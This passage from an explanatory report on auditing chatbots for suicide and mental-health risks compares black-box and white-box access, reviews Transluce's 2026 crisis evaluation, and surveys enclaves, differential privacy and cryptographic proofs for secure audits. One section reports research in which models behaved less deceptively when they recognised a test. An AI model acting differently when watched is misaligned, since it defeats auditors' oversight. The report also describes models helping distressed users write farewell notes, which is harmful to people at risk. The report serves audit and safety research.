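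The remaining criticism is that black-box tests give little help with repairs. Developers can train the model on the failures an auditor found, but this may not fix the underlying problem. O'Neil answers that auditors shouldn't be paid to fix what they find, because they would then have an incentive to find fixable problems. Her point about the conflict of interest is good, but an auditor still has to check whether the developer's repair worked. Without the old and new versions of the model, or the data used for the repair, the auditor can only try more prompts.

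Developers have a stake in how this question is answered. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

### What white-box access adds

An auditor with white-box access can examine why a chatbot missed a sign of suicidal intent. One method is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input instead of its replies. The auditor records this activity during conversations that clinicians have labelled as showing risk or no risk, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. The auditor then tries the probe on new conversations in which the chatbot failed to respond to a hint of suicidal intent.

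If the probe detects the risk in those conversations, the model had information about it but did not act on it, and the developer may need to change how it trains the model to respond. If no probe can find the risk, the model may not have detected the hint, and more examples of indirect distress might help. Neither result is conclusive, because a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, and a better probe might find a risk that a simple one misses.

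Probes could also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is very hard to get from replies. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of good replies. This reasoning is harder to apply to suicide risk because a safe chatbot needs to recognise when a user is in danger.

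White-box access also lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the probability of a harmful reply, then make the changes that increase it. With text, this often produces strings of characters that no person would type. Such a string can reveal a weakness in the model, but it is little evidence of what a distressed teenager will encounter. Auditors can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which may expose a failure before anyone has found the words that trigger it. Casper and colleagues describe this as a developing technique, and the evidence they cite that it predicts how well a model resists ordinary inputs comes from vision models.

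Brief retraining tests how firmly the developer has suppressed a harmful ability. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. People who use a consumer app can't retrain its model, so this weakness matters less for them than for businesses that adapt a model for their own products.

### Models that recognise a test

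A chatbot may behave better in a test because the conversation looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes black-box results unreliable. Apollo Research wrote the paper with AVERI, the organisation that published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The argument concerns loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop AI systems, and its evidence comes mostly from tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour.

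Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning that o3 produces before it acts. When they removed passages in which the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions, a measure of deception, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, this is much better evidence than a correlation that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. An auditor with only black-box access can't make these edits.

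Models can show signs of recognising a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time. It found signs of awareness only in the internal activity 6.5% of the time. Another technique, which translates internal activity into text, found unwritten signs 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

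If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a self-harm test, the distortion depends on how often it recognises one. Suppose a model fails in 2% of real risky conversations but never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognised 6.5% of the test conversations, the auditor would measure a failure rate of about 1.9%, and if it recognised 16%, about 1.7%. These errors are smaller than many other errors in such tests. But if the model recognised 90%, the auditor would measure only 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

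Apollo Research's article doesn't indicate which of these cases applies to conversations about suicide. Simulated users can be easy to spot, as the early ones in VERA-MH were. Recognizing a test could also make a chatbot look worse, if it treated the conversation as fiction and became less careful. An auditor without internal access can reduce the problem by using real transcripts, as DelusionEval does. With white-box access, the auditor could suppress the model's awareness of being tested, rerun the same conversations, and see whether the failure rate changed.

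Apollo Research asks developers to give outside evaluators the model's full written reasoning, its internal activity, versions with weaker safeguards and the ability to retrain it. It also wants outsiders to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show this is unnecessary. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator and would benefit from this access. For self-harm testing, access to a version without filters and to the filters' records would probably be more useful at first than access to the model's internal activity, because it would help auditors determine which component is preventing harm.

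### What the internals cannot show about people

Even complete access to a model would not show how a conversation affected the user. Auditors might find with a probe that the model detected a user's despair, and confirm from a log that a helpline number appeared, but they could not learn from either whether the user called the number or felt less alone. In the Raine case, both sides have Adam's chats but disagree about what caused his death. OpenAI's logs could establish what the filter did, but not what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied differently.

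Incident logs also depend on somebody telling the company. According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT's role in Adam's death would have stayed hidden if his family had not searched his devices. Even a developer with an honest, well-kept log could be unaware of most of the deaths that followed conversations with its chatbot.

Researchers would have to follow users over time to learn how chatbots affect them. Simply comparing people who talk to chatbots about suicide with people who don't would be misleading, because many in the first group were already at risk. Developers could make a fairer comparison when they introduce a new safeguard by giving it to a randomly chosen half of consenting users a few weeks early. Researchers could then ask both halves whether they had sought help or told someone how they felt. A study of ordinary size couldn't detect a difference in deaths, because they would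 be too rare. OpenAI already runs randomised comparisons before it updates ChatGPT, but the measures it listed in its account of the GPT-4o update were ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

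## What did Transluce's 2026 evaluation gain from privileged access?

In August 2026, Transluce published a large test of how chatbots respond to people in mental health crises. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with their APIs. Most auditors get neither kind of help, so the study is a useful example of how much an auditor can learn when developers give limited access.

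### How the test worked

Transluce had 157 simulated users talk to 77 variants of AI systems released between May 2024 and July 2026. The systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The simulated users were in crisis, with problems including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, and many were designed to be difficult cases.

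The evaluation produced more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages. The average conversation had about 20 messages, making it about as long as the longest ones in SIM-VAIL but much shorter than some of the real chats in DelusionEval. If the conversations were evenly divided, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user.

Transluce says it uses simulations because they don't expose anyone in crisis to a harmful reply and because the same user profile can talk to many models. Real people never have the same conversation twice, so an auditor who compared ordinary chats with an old model and a new one couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or the user. Simulations don't fully solve this problem, because a simulated user reacts to what the chatbot says and two conversations with the same profile can soon diverge.

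Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation.

Results for the exploratory behaviours need more caution. It is less clear how much these behaviours harm people, and a pattern that researchers notice in their own data may partly be due to chance. Testing 14 behaviours across 77 variants produces 1,078 separate rates, any of which could look striking. Retesting the same behaviours with new simulated users would give stronger evidence.

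Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges using human labels, automated diagnostics and the information about real traffic. Human labels can show whether a judge agrees with people about what a chatbot did. But an auditor needs information about a product's real users to check whether simulated users resemble them, and developers have most of that information.

### The two kinds of access

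| | Patterns from real chats | Comparison of apps and APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers involved | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Who did the analysis | The developers | Transluce |
| What Transluce could check | Whether its simulated users matched the patterns | How the chatbots behaved in the app and through the API |
| What Transluce took on trust | That the patterns accurately described the chats | That the app worked as it does for ordinary users |

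OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, according to Axios. The scan covered a week of chats, according to the Axios newsletter (2026). Transluce then adjusted its simulated users to be more like the people in those chats.

This is outside-the-box access. It provides real conversations with people at risk, which K-Bench's designers did not have to compare with their simulated patients. A week of ChatGPT conversations includes a great many of these.

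Patterns also reveal less than transcripts about how a conversation goes wrong. DelusionEval had chats from only 18 people, but the transcripts made it possible to follow each conversation. An auditor can't do this knowing only how often people mention a subject or how they tend to raise it. A one-week scan would also include only a small part of a problem that develops slowly, such as a delusion that grows over two months of daily chats.

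The accuracy of the patterns depends on how well the developers' scans found the relevant conversations. If a scan missed people who only hinted at suicidal thoughts, the patterns would make users seem more open about their distress than they are, and simulated users based on those patterns would be too open as well. Transluce could not have detected this error from the patterns alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had an interest in the results, because the information they provided helped shape a test of their own models. A developer could make the test easier by describing its users as less troubled than they are. This would probably distort comparisons between models only slightly, since Transluce used the same simulated users for every developer. It would distort the absolute failure rates more, because every model would look safer than it is.

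An auditor could check this kind of arrangement without reading any real chats. The auditor would write a few hundred conversations, some with open signs of risk and some with only hints, and ask the developer to run its scan on them. If the patterns it returned left out most of the hints, the scan of real chats probably missed similar hints too.

Neither Google DeepMind nor the five developers outside the collaboration contributed usage patterns, so the simulated users may be less like the people who talk to Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek. People may choose different chatbots for different purposes, and someone who uses one mainly for role-play might express distress differently from someone who uses another at work.

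### Newer models did much better

In tests through the API, Transluce found almost no cases of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide. These models were also much more likely than earlier ones to help users connect with other people for support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. The rates for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 were between 69% and 82%.

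This is a large improvement. Even the worst of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania only about half as often as the best of those three older models. But it still did so about 18 times as often as the best of the newest models, so a user with psychosis or mania can't assume that a chatbot is safe because it is new.

Transluce deliberately included many difficult cases, so the rate among all real users who show signs of mania or psychosis could be far lower than the 36% on this test.

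The result for suicide also leaves some uncertainty about individual models. If one variant never endorsed suicide in its roughly 650 conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.9%, assuming the same correlation of 0.3 between repeated conversations. The bound would be higher for suicidal users, because only some of the 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts. Combining results from many recent models would make the average more certain, but the evidence would still come from the same 157 profiles.

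The older models may have looked worse in this test than they were in their apps. By 2026 their developers had removed them from the consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API. Transluce warns that they may have behaved differently with the apps' instructions and safeguards. In Kirgis and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o was less harmful in the app than through the API. If the same was true of the older models here, the improvement for users was smaller than in the API figures.

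Privileged access came too late to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 in their apps, because the developers had already withdrawn the models. Transluce says both are among the models that have been associated with cases of suicide and psychosis, so it would be especially useful to know how their apps behaved. Google and OpenAI deny the allegations in the lawsuits against them, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*. An auditor with standing access could have saved a full set of app conversations before the models were withdrawn.

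The Chinese models performed worse overall. Jordan News reports that they reinforced delusional thinking more often and were less likely to direct users to other people for help. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not give Transluce special access, so Transluce could not make the same comparison between their APIs and their apps.

Transluce did not see how any of the developers trained their models, so it can't say why the newer ones did better. They may have learned to recognise a crisis more reliably, or learned a few safe responses that work well in conversations like the ones tested. The second improvement would be more likely to disappear when someone expresses distress in an unfamiliar way.

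### Farewell notes and fiction

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the story might be about the user's own suicide. In the few cases where they helped someone prepare for death, it was usually with a task such as writing farewell notes to loved ones.

Transluce classes the creative writing as a grey area, with good reason. Novelists write about suicide, as do people who have lost someone to it, and some people find it easier to describe their own despair through a character. A chatbot that refused all of them would fail many people who were in no danger. An auditor should therefore also test the same requests with simulated users who show no sign of distress. A model that helps both groups equally is probably failing to detect the warning signs or act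 on them, and refusing both groups shows only that the model avoids the subject.

A request for a farewell note is less ambiguous when the user has already said that they want to die. Even then, a filter for dangerous information probably wouldn't catch the request. The chatbot has to connect an ordinary writing task with what the user said earlier. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting this and will still help.

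During the research, a friend also showed Schwettmann fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. One case can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that the problem also occurs outside simulated conversations.

Helpful and harmful behaviour now often appear in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support and still write the farewell note or story they asked for. Axios describes this as an improvement because older models were more likely to produce the harmful material without expressing concern, though adding a hotline to the reply doesn't solve the problem.

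Transluce's test scores each behaviour separately, which prevents helpline referrals from hiding harmful help. Suppose an old model helps with a farewell note in 20 of 100 conversations and never mentions a helpline, while a new model helps in the same 20 but always includes one. Referrals would increase greatly, but the new model would give harmful help just as often. If an auditor combined the two measures, the score could improve even though users still got the notes.

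### The apps were not generally safer

Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the consumer app than through the API, apart from the banners that show crisis resources. This is probably the most valuable result of the privileged access, because it weakens Anthropic's objection to the test of election answers. Developers who object to an API test of replies to people in crisis would now need to show that the safeguards missing from it make a difference.

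The finding is broadly consistent with the smaller comparisons by Kirgis and colleagues and the McGill team. GPT-4o, the clearest exception in those comparisons, is one of the models Transluce could no longer test in the app.

At least two explanations are possible. The app's instructions and filters may have little effect on what the model writes, in which case most of the safety comes from the model's training. Or the app may make some replies safer and others worse, and the effects roughly cancel out. A developer could find out which is right by running the same conversations with each part of the app switched off in turn.

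An app could still be safer in some respects even if apps are not *generally* safer. It might protect teenagers better but not adults, or reduce one harmful behaviour without affecting the other 13. An auditor who wants to know about a particular group or product should still test the app.

Auditors without special access can also compare apps and APIs, but they have to either copy messages by hand or risk a ban by automating a browser. Cooperation from the developer should make these problems easier to avoid. The developer would also find it harder to object later that the auditor tested the wrong product.

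The disadvantage of privileged access is that the developer knows about the test and could in principle give the auditor a more careful version of the app, or one without the limits that ordinary users encounter. An auditor can guard against this by repeating a small share of the conversations on ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know about. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor should not rely on the privileged access.

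### What Transluce published

Transluce released two datasets. SimMH-Chat contains transcripts of more than 50,000 simulated conversations, over a million results from the judges, the simulated users, and the scoring rubrics. MHUsage describes how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, in a form designed to protect their privacy.

SimMH-Chat lets other researchers check much of the work. They could have clinicians read a sample of the conversations, or run a different judge on all of them and see whether the ranking of models changes. They could also check each simulated user's results to see whether a model's failures are spread across many users or come from a few.

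Outsiders can use MHUsage to compare the simulated users with the patterns from real chats, but not to check those patterns against the chats themselves. They therefore have to trust OpenAI and Anthropic on the same points as Transluce did.

Developers can train on simulated users and rubrics once they are published. Transluce accepted this risk, unlike the K-Bench team. Publishing them makes the 2026 results easier to trust, but it makes any later results from the same 157 simulated users harder to interpret. According to Axios, Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of the year. Other auditors could use them to create new simulated users.

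Transluce also published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Readers can see what kind of conditions Transluce accepted, and other auditors can use the template as a starting point for their own negotiations. The template may not show every change that an individual company asked for.

A separate disclosure describes the conditions Transluce worked under and how they may have affected the evaluation's independence, access and transparency. It follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations.

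The same standard requires evaluators to have a policy on reporting the flaws they discover. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. It defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that malicious people could exploit to cause harm soon and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce tells the developer about these vulnerabilities before publishing, as is normal in cybersecurity.

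Most problems with a model's behaviour, including those that affect users' wellbeing, count as behavioural flaws rather than security vulnerabilities. This makes sense for a finding such as the help with farewell notes, because an attacker gains nothing from learning about it and the developer has no simple patch to install before publication. But a technique that reliably got round a chatbot's safeguards on many subjects could count as a security vulnerability, even if an auditor found it while testing for self-harm.

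### How the companies responded

All three companies that cooperated gave statements to Axios. OpenAI said the results showed "encouraging progress" by its own models and those of other labs, and that it was doing more work with clinicians and researchers. Megan Jones Bell of Google said Gemini "continues to improve" and that the company was applying its experience helping people find crisis support to its AI tools.

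Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards work and where they could improve. It pointed to its training, which draws on expert advice, and to classifiers that detect signs of crisis and offer support in real time. Transluce found the apps generally safer than the APIs only in offering crisis resources.

None of these statements disputes the findings, mentions the help with farewell notes and fiction, or commits the company to a particular change. Because Transluce released its simulated users and rubrics, outsiders can repeat the relevant conversations with later models to see whether that help becomes less common. They would also need to write some new conversations, in case the developers have trained on the originals.

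Schwettmann told Axios that there will always be failures and the solution is to anticipate them rather than create a perfect model. Transluce hopes to adapt its approach to other subjects, possibly including eating disorders, harmful manipulation and political persuasion.

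## How can deeper access be given without leaking the model, users' chats or the test prompts?

Deeper access puts three kinds of private material at risk. The developer's model weights, or trade secrets such as its training methods, could leak. Strangers could read what users told a chatbot about wanting to die. The auditor's prompts become much less useful as tests once the developer can train on them.

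Protecting one of these can expose another. For example, a developer that logs everything an outside auditor sends can spot an attempt to copy the model, but it also sees all of the auditor's test prompts.

### Research APIs

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the leak as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

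Structured access avoids this risk by letting the auditor perform specified tasks on a model that stays on the developer's servers. In a 2023 report, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what outside researchers would need from such a service, including ways to sample replies and to inspect, retrain and modify the model. A developer can offer some of this through a research API, a programming interface with extra functions for approved users. For a self-harm audit, the API could return the model's unfiltered draft, the filter's score and the final reply, so the auditor could tell whether the model or the filter had prevented harm.

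Detailed outputs can still reveal design secrets. Before choosing each token, a model converts an internal list of *d* numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Across all prompts, these lists of scores can vary in only *d* independent directions. Anyone who collects enough complete lists can therefore calculate *d*, which a competitor could use to help estimate the model's size. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on this kind of reverse engineering as a reason to be careful about sharing token probabilities.

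The paper recommends safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every action, and access limited to what the task requires. These take staff time to set up, and developers may have few people with the right experience. The auditor must also trust the developer to connect the API to the real model. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the prompts it receives, but the auditor has no easy way to check whether the developer complies.

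### Supervised work on site

Some material, such as incident reports or the minutes of a launch decision, is hard to send through an API. The developer can show it to the auditor in a supervised room, on a computer with no outside connection. Embedded assessors, who work on a developer's premises or within its systems under an agreed scope, can examine such material over a longer period.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site work the most secure option but don't think it is feasible yet as a general international system. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supports nuclear inspectors, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Tlaie and Farrell suggest voluntary visits in the meantime.

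Supervision protects the developer's secrets better than it protects users' privacy, because a supervised auditor still reads the private conversations. Removing names may not be enough, because people in distress often mention their family, job or town, and software missed some identifying details in the DelusionEval transcripts. Auditors could read only the chats of users who agree to it, but those users may differ from other users.

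### Questions that return only counts

An auditor can learn a lot about a filter without reading any chats. The auditor writes a program, and the developer checks that it doesn't export any text, runs it on the records and returns only totals. The program might count how many users the filter flagged last month and how many of them saw a crisis banner. It could also run an automated judge on 10,000 random conversations that the filter didn't flag, to estimate how many the filter missed. Transluce's anonymised patterns came from a looser arrangement, in which the developers did the analysis themselves.

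Totals can still identify someone. Suppose an auditor asks how many users in a small town the suicide filter flagged, then repeats the question but leaves out everyone who joined on 3 May. If the answers are 12 and 11, and only one person in the town joined that day, the auditor knows that this person's messages triggered the filter. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting the types of query an evaluator can make and adding random noise to the results through a method called differential privacy.

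Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the answer. Adding or removing one user's records can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer and auditor choose ε in advance. For a count of users, the program can achieve this by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε.

With ε = 0.1, the probability of any result can change by at most about 10.5%, and the noise will change a count by less than 30 95% of the time. Noise of that size hardly matters for a count of 12,000 flagged users, but it makes a count of 12 useless. The method therefore works well for measuring how often a filter acts, but poorly for studying the rare cases in which it fails.

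The calculation also assumes that each user can change the count by no more than one. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of one user's messages. To hide that user in a count of flagged messages, the program would have to add at least 377 times as much noise, so counting users is better. The privacy loss also adds up across queries. After 50 queries with ε = 0.1, the total is 5 and the guaranteed limit has grown from 10.5% to a factor of almost 150. The auditor should therefore choose queries carefully and agree on a maximum number.

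The auditor still has to trust the developer to run the program on all the records. The auditor can partly check this by asking 200 volunteers to include an unusual but harmless phrase in a chat, then asking how many users' chats contained it. An answer of 190 could be explained by the noise, while an answer of 60 would suggest that many records were missing.

### Enclaves

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a program its operator can't read and can prove which program ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run hidden prompts on a hidden model. Their procedure works as follows:

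1. The auditor agrees on the test program and prompts with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a public key and a secret key.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the image changes. It then signs the hash and the public key. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published image. Each then encrypts its own material so that only the enclave can open it.
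5. The enclave runs the test and releases a single combined result.
6. A new attestation, which the enclave posts to a public log, ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the prompts.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, compressed to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, including one for toxic replies. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) generated 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much.

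Most of the slowdown came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. The same compressed model ran at 2.04 tokens per second on a similar machine without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues think a production version on suitable GPUs could cost as little as five times as much as normal use. But they noted that a model could not yet be split across several protected GPUs, a serious limit for models too large for one.

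Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in this case was Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware, and a false result would then go undetected only if it appeared on every machine. But a flaw in any one of the machines could leak the weights or the prompts.

### A secret test with the filter on and off

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret conversations, each ending with a message from a user who may be at risk of suicide. The developer loads its model and safety filter into an enclave, and the auditor loads the conversations and an automated judge. With the filter off, the model writes one reply to each conversation. The enclave then passes the same 1,000 replies through the filter, so random variation in the model's replies can't affect the comparison between filtered and unfiltered results. If the filter also reads users' messages, the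 enclave has to run that check as well.

In this invented example, the judge finds 40 harmful replies with the filter off and eight with it on. The filter also blocks 48 of the 960 acceptable drafts. The model therefore fails in 4% of the conversations, and the filter catches 80% of the failures but blocks 5% of the acceptable drafts. Because the 80% comes from only 40 failures, the true figure could be from about 65% to 90%.

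| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The three counts and the hashes of the model and filter | The weights, the filter's design and the replies |
| Developer | The three counts and the hash of the test | The conversations and the judge's criteria |
| Regulator | The three counts, the conversations and the test program | The weights, the filter's design and the replies |
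| Public | The three counts and the signed record | Everything else |

If replies averaged 200 tokens, writing the drafts would take the prototype about 30 hours and cost about $12. The GPU would take about 17 minutes and cost about 24 cents. The judge would add to the time and cost, and a commercial chatbot's model would probably be much larger.

The auditor's program could leak almost none of the model's weights through the three counts. Each count is between 0 and 1,000, so together they can carry only about 30 bits of information, while the compressed Llama model contains about 32 billion. For the same reason, the developer can learn almost nothing about the conversations from the counts.

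Because of this secrecy, nobody can read the replies to see whether the judge was right, and the developer doesn't know what to fix. As a compromise, the enclave could release the 40 conversations with harmful drafts and a random 40 of the others. Clinicians could check the judge's verdicts on these, and the developer could study the failures. The auditor would then retire those 80 conversations and keep the other 920 for the next model.

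### What an attestation does not prove

The biggest gap is that an attestation doesn't prove that the public uses the system the auditor tested. A developer could load a safer model into the enclave than the one it serves in its app.

Schnabl and colleagues partly solve this by also running users' conversations in an enclave. Each reply then comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and its score. But the developer would have to serve all its users this way, at much greater cost. The link also covers only what was hashed, so if that was just the weights, the developer could loosen the filter after the audit without breaking the link.

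The developer could include the app's hidden instructions, filter and other settings in the hash, but then even a harmless change to the instructions would produce a new hash. Because the hash can't show whether a change matters, the developer would need a new audit after every update, or a rule about which updates are small enough to go without one.

An easier check is to send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the app, and compare the replies with the statistical method for detecting a changed model. A large difference would show that the systems aren't the same, but a small one would be only weak evidence that they are, because harmless prompts test so little of the app.

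A similar problem arises if the model has to be compressed to fit in the enclave. The attestation can prove that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed Llama model answered 51.4% correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU, though other settings also differed.

An enclave hides the test from the developer's staff but not from the model, which may still detect that the conversation is artificial. The enclave also can't improve poor criteria or an unreliable judge. If the auditor's program analyses users' chats in an enclave, the attestation shows that the program ran, but not that the developer supplied all the chats.

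Lastly, the hardware may have weaknesses. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's description of confidential computing on its H100 processor excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". This matters if the developer owns the data centre, because the developer then has physical possession of the machine holding the auditor's prompts. A data centre that neither side controls would be safer. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company, published a design in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines that have started with the approved software. According to noze, they described it as "just a sketch of our research".

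### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, the statement might be that a particular model gave a particular output. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. It then runs the model on the prompt and produces a proof. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

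The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They used a tiny language model and needed a separate proof for each token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes a measurement of zkLLM, an earlier system for larger models. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated the time for a full audit by adding up separate measurements of its components. Solberg (2026) proved whole replies from a much larger model in *Sable*, which also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

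| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens (estimate) | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

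The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems used different hardware and proved different things. On ordinary processors, proofs remain slow even for small, old models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that a proof for 16 tokens took 104 seconds with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds with a larger one.

With zkLLMPoT, the developer must commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. But the developer needs the texts to run the test, and can then train its next model on them. An enclave keeps the prompts secret from the developer, so the auditor can reuse them.

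zkLLMPoT also proves a numerical score, such as how probable the model considers a given text. An auditor could compare the probability of a supportive reply written by a clinician with that of a harmful one. This wouldn't show what the model would actually write or whether a judge would approve of it. To prove a judge's verdict as well, the developer would need a second proof covering the judge's own calculations.

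Sable can prove how a complete reply was generated, including the random choices. A developer that controls these choices could generate ten replies to each prompt and submit the safest, so a conversation that produces a harmful reply half the time would appear safe 99.9% of the time. Sable prevents this by using random numbers that depend on a value supplied by the person requesting the reply. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices, and by default each of its proofs covers only one token.

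At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request, proofs for 1,000 conversations would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one GPU. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak its weights. Twenty audits of this size would produce that many. Sable is therefore suited to models whose weights are already public.

Sable also replaces a model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs exactly reproducible calculations. The whole-number version chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, so the two would soon write different replies. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, but those tests don't measure whether they handle a suicidal user equally well. The proof would apply to the public chatbot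 only if the developer used the whole-number version there too.

Proofs can help show that the public chatbot uses the audited model. South and colleagues suggest letting users or auditors challenge individual replies after the fact, so the developer has to produce a proof only when someone asks. If the developer used another model for 5% of its replies, an auditor who challenged 60 random replies would have a 95% chance of catching it. The proof would have to include the app's hidden instructions and any memory of earlier chats, because those are also part of the model's input.

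Methods that need less computation give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes checking a sample of the calculations, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes but reveals some of the weights to the auditor. Cankaya (2026) predicted a model's exact calculations across different generations of NVIDIA hardware. A trusted organisation that held a copy of the weights could use this to rerun a conversation and confirm which model had produced it.

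Computations can also run on data that stays encrypted, or that is split among several parties so that none of them sees all of it. In principle, either method could hide both the prompts and the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add significant overhead, and in 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered the encrypted method far from ready for modern language models.

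For now, an enclave is the better choice for a self-harm test with secret prompts, because it can hide them from the developer and run the model, filter and judge together. Proofs are more useful for confirming which model produced a particular reply, especially if the auditor and developer can't agree on hardware to trust.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three access levels in January 2026, partly to spell out what the EU's code of practice means by "appropriate" access. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

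| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Replies, written reasoning, versions without refusal training, and the ability to turn filters on and off | Token probabilities, retraining on the auditor's data, and the filters' responses | Internal activity and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System instructions, the design of the filters and measures of their performance | Settings used when the model runs, and details of the developer's test methods | Filter thresholds, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
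| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 access, labelled "black-box", gives an auditor much more than an ordinary user gets. The auditor could compare the chatbot with its filters on and off. With AL2, the auditor could also see how the filter responded to each message, and with AL3, the score at which it acts.

None of the levels includes users' chats or records of how people use the product. The closest item in the paper is a list of the types of incident the developer tracks. This suits the paper's purpose of finding out before release whether a model could help someone do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator can study that without knowing anything about the model's users. But in a self-harm audit, the danger depends much more on who is talking to the chatbot and how the whole product responds.

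### The security risks

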